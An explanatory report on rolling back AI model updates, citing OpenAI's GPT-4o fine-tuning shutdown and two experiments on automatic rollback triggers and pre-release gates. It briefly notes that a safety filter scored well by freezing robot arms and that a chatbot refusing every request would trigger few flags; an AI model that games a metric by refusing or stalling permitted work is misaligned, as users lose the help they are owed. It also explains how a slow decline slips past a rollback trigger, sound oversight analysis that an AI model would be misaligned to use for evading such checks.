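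OpenAI sometimes lets developers pay for dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown date. Otherwise, customers who have fine-tuned a model lose their version when the base model shuts down. OpenAI will stop existing customers from starting new fine-tuning jobs on its self-serve platform on January 6, 2027, eight days before it plans to shut down the dated GPT-4o snapshots. After the shutdown, a company without dedicated capacity will be unable to use its fine-tuned GPT-4o or train a replacement on that platform.

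### Two experiments with automatic rollback

Two groups tested software that reverses bad updates automatically. Atreja and colleagues' system improves a small language model by collecting its mistakes, building training data from them and retraining the model. It then tests the new version on those mistakes and on a sample of requests that the old version handled correctly. It accepts the new version only if no more than two requests in that sample now get wrong answers, and it restores the old version if the overall score falls.

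In a trial by Atreja and colleagues, a model sorted users' requests into 30 categories. The first retraining raised its accuracy from 84.9 to 99.3 percent. The second lowered it to 98.5 percent, and the system went back to the version from the first retraining. If both retrained versions were tested on all 2,999 logged requests, errors rose from about 21 to 45, an increase that chance would rarely cause.

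On a smaller test set, the same rule would often revert updates because of noise, since an update with no real effect has roughly an even chance of scoring lower. Reverting unnecessarily does little harm when the model takes a few minutes to train. The system also made this decision while still looking for a better version, so the trial resembles a check before release more than withdrawing a model from users.

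In seven larger simulations, the system kept or improved its models' performance as the training records became less reliable, whereas simple retraining made most of the models worse. The system also filtered out bad records and could try twice in each round, so the results don't show how much of the benefit came from rollback.

Qin and colleagues tested rollback after deployment on two simulated robot arms that had to fit a peg into a hole. They did four runs of 13 training rounds each. In three rounds of every run, they damaged the new version by adding random noise to its weights. The software deployed every version, then restored the previous one if the average reward fell more than 15 percent below the median of the last three results.

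This trigger caught all three damaged versions in three of the runs and none in the fourth, where the measured drops were 9.5, 6.0 and 13.4 percent, all within the permitted 15. The trigger never fired on an undamaged version. In a follow-up test on saved versions, it also never fired on mildly damaged ones, even in a run where the average loss was 12.7 percent.

Rollback also didn't speed up recovery. With or without it, performance usually returned to normal after about one more round, since further training repaired most of the damage.

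This trigger can miss a slow decline because the reference point falls too. If each update lowers performance by 5 percent, the median of the previous three results is the result from two updates ago, and the newest version is only 9.75 percent below it. The trigger doesn't fire, even though performance is down by 40 percent after ten updates. It would miss any steady decline of up to about 7.8 percent per update.

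Qin and colleagues also tested a gate before deployment. It ran the new and current versions 30 times each and accepted the new one only if its average reward was no more than 10 percent lower. The gate stopped all 12 damaged versions. That was almost guaranteed, because Qin and colleagues had made the damage large enough to lower the reward by at least 16 percent.

The more informative result is that the gate rejected 22.5 percent of the versions that Qin and colleagues had not damaged, with rates of 0, 0, 40 and 50 percent in the four runs. Some of the rejected versions may have been worse, since ordinary training can also cause regressions. The researchers recommend using a gate before rollback, because a rollback trigger can react only after a bad version is in use.

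This gate would probably not have stopped the slow decline either, because each version in the example is only 5 percent worse than the one before. With a frozen baseline, it would probably have rejected the third update.

### What a usable rollback requires

To undo an update, a company needs a complete earlier version, including the system prompt, harness, settings and safety filters that went with the weights. It also has to keep that version long enough for problems with the update to appear. If unhealthy reliance on a chatbot takes a month to appear, a company that deletes the old version after two weeks can't go back to it.

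The company also needs enough chips to serve the old version to everyone. Keeping a small holdout group of users on that version can help, because a working copy stays in use. But if the group contains 2 percent of users, the company would have to expand the old version's capacity about fiftyfold for a full rollback.

Before the release, the company should decide what will trigger a rollback, what it will measure, which version it will compare against, and who can order one. Otherwise, people may explain away a bad sign because other results look good, as happened before the GPT-4o update launched.

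One measure is rarely enough to decide whether to undo an update, so a trigger that counts violations should also check that the model still does its job. Qin and colleagues built a safety filter for their robots that prevented 98 to 100 percent of rule violations on five of six tasks, but mostly by stopping the arms from moving. Similarly, a chatbot that refused every request would cause few content flags.

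Finally, the company should rehearse rollbacks. Qin and colleagues discovered only by reading their system's code that two of its three learning methods had never run, although its records listed them as active. A rollback procedure could have the same problem, and without a rehearsal the company might not find out until it needed to undo an update.

A company could rehearse a rollback by sending 1 percent of users back to the old version on an ordinary day, checking that that version works with current memories and tools, and estimating how long a full switch would take. A company that releases a checkpoint every five hours would have four or five more updates scheduled during a 24-hour rollback, so it should also practice stopping the releases.
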